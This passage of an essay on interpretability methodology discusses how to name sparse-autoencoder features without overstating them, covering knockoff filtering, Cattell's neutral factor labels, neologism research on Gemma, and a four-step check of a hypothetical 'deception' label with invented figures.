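Enkhbayar applied this method to sentences from film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. The test covered the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE on Pythia 70M, with q set at 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed, so the rule allows at most 11 at or below −0.158. If the assumptions hold, we should expect no more than about 13 of the 129 to be false discoveries, though the number in any single study could be higher.

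The study generated its knockoffs by assuming that activations follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful because most SAE features are zero on most texts. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and the study did not check whether the same features would pass on new reviews.

The word "real" in the title also overstates the result. The test measured only whether a feature helps tell positive reviews from negative ones, yet Enkhbayar describes the features that failed as noise or spurious correlations. A feature that detected the Golden Gate Bridge perfectly would probably fail this test, and so would a feature that only repeats information from the other features.

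Knockoffs can't test a name because the calculation doesn't include one. The highest-ranked feature, number 8905, fired on 74% of the sentences. Its W of 1.553 would be the same if someone called it "praise", "opinions about acting" or "adjectives", and any of these could help predict whether a review is positive. Enkhbayar lists the features only by number and acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what they represent. The method would be most useful as a first step, so that labellers don't spend time naming features that seem predictive only by chance.

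### Names that suggest less

Another way to prevent wrong conclusions is to choose a name that suggests very little. Raymond Cattell, whose groups of adjectives led to the five-factor model, did this more than most psychologists. He identified the factors in his personality questionnaire by letters and coined words for many of them. A tender-minded person was high in "premsia", from "protected emotional sensitivity", and a socially bold one was high in "parmia", from "parasympathetic immunity". He numbered factors from other kinds of tests in a "Universal Index", so a factor such as U.I. 24 could keep its number if psychologists changed their minds about what it was.

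Unlike the index numbers, the coined words weren't neutral. "Parmia" was based on a theory about the nervous system, which was harder to question because few readers would have recognized it in the name. The words were also hard to remember. Later versions of the questionnaire call the two factors "Sensitivity" and "Social Boldness".

Roman numerals lasted longer as labels. "Factor V" avoids the associations of "Intellect" and "Openness", but it risks the jingle fallacy because the shared name makes the very different German and Dutch fifth factors sound like versions of the same trait.

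An SAE feature's number doesn't have this problem, since it refers to one unit of one SAE. But it is useless outside that SAE, because another team's feature with the same number will be unrelated. A list of the words that a feature responds to or promotes is more informative. "Promotes 'trust' and 'distrust'" is clumsier than "trust", but it is less misleading, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Some features have no clear list of words, so a researcher would have to describe example texts instead.

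Less suggestive names also have a drawback, because ordinary words support some correct predictions, as "desperate" and "calm" did for blackmail. A reasonable compromise is to report results by feature number, add a plain description of the evidence, and use the everyday word only when its further implications have been tested and confirmed. "Feature 4812, which fires on false statements in dialogue" is longer than "the deception feature", but the full description only needs to appear once in a paper.

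### New words for people and models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, prefer to create new words for a model's concepts. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an early language model whose activation tracked whether a review was positive. They suggest writing "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that the model's concept probably differs from the human one in ways researchers have not yet found.

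Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that existing words are enough because a longer description can express anything. They agree that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of using the word "house". Without that word, people also couldn't form others like "houseboat". Their argument that new words reduce confirmation bias is plausible, but they don't test it on readers. The small M may not help much, because it still follows the word "sentiment", and people quoting the result could easily drop the letter.

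A second study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence about how much a short name leaves out. The researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only the numbers that represent those words. Each training example used a new word to request a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering one, and included a reply of that kind. They then asked the model what the new words meant.

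Plug-in evaluation checks the model's explanations by putting each one into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows what percentage of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples each version reproduced. A figure above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

| Quality of the answer | New word | Long description | First one-word synonym |
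|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, while the first synonym lost about three quarters of the effect. Even the best synonym for each quality averaged only 39%. This is a good reason to distrust one-word labels, at least for describing what a model will do. But long descriptions don't always work either. The one for answers full of "like" failed badly.

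An explanation can pass the plug-in test and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word meaning "one sentence long". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" works as an instruction to both models, but a person who read it as a feature's label probably wouldn't think of brevity. The test shows whether a label has the right effect on a model, and researchers need a separate check of what it suggests to people.

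### Checking a single label

A researcher who wants to base a conclusion on one label can combine several of these practices in four steps. Suppose feature 4812 is labeled "deception", and the researcher plans to conclude that a model deceives its users in 8% of conversations.

1. **Ask independent labellers.** Several people describe the feature without seeing the proposed label or each other's answers. They see texts from the full range of activation, including texts on which the feature is silent. If some write "lying" and others "characters in stories", the researcher has found a rival name. Agreement is weaker evidence, since they could all have focused on the same striking example. Raters who don't know the hypothesis can also reveal what a name leaves out, as social desirability did for the "Pinocchio dimension".

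2. **Write down the rival before testing.** Here it is "fiction". The researcher also records which results would favour each name, because almost any result can seem to fit a name afterwards. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend the same for claims about what a component does. An intervention can show that a component matters while leaving several accounts of its role open, so researchers should state the role and design interventions that distinguish it from the alternatives.

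3. **Test cases on which the names disagree.** A novel in which a character lies is no help, because both names predict that the feature will fire. A lie in a business email and an honest remark in a novel are much more informative. The researcher collects 100 new passages of each kind and counts how many activate the feature. The figures are invented.

| | In fiction | Outside fiction |
|---|---|---|
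| Someone is deceiving | 81% | 14% |
| Nobody is deceiving | 76% | 3% |

The name "deception" predicts high figures in the top row, and "fiction" predicts high figures in the left-hand column. The results clearly favour "fiction", although the difference between 14% and 3% suggests that deception also has a small effect.

Steering can test whether the same name fits what the feature does. Suppose the feature is turned up and the model is asked for directions to the station. It should give false directions if "deception" is the right name, and might begin a story if "fiction" is. Researchers should also try more than one kind of intervention. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only temporary problems. The sudden change also disturbs other circuits, so an experiment using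 only that method would exaggerate what the region does. Turning off a feature could likewise disturb other parts of the model and exaggerate what the feature does.

4. **Rewrite the conclusion with the number.** "The model deceives its users in 8% of conversations" becomes "Feature 4812 is active in 8% of conversations." After the tests, the researcher can add that the feature fires mostly on fiction, so many of these users may simply have asked for a story. To find out how often the model deceives people, the researcher would have to read the conversations and look for lies.
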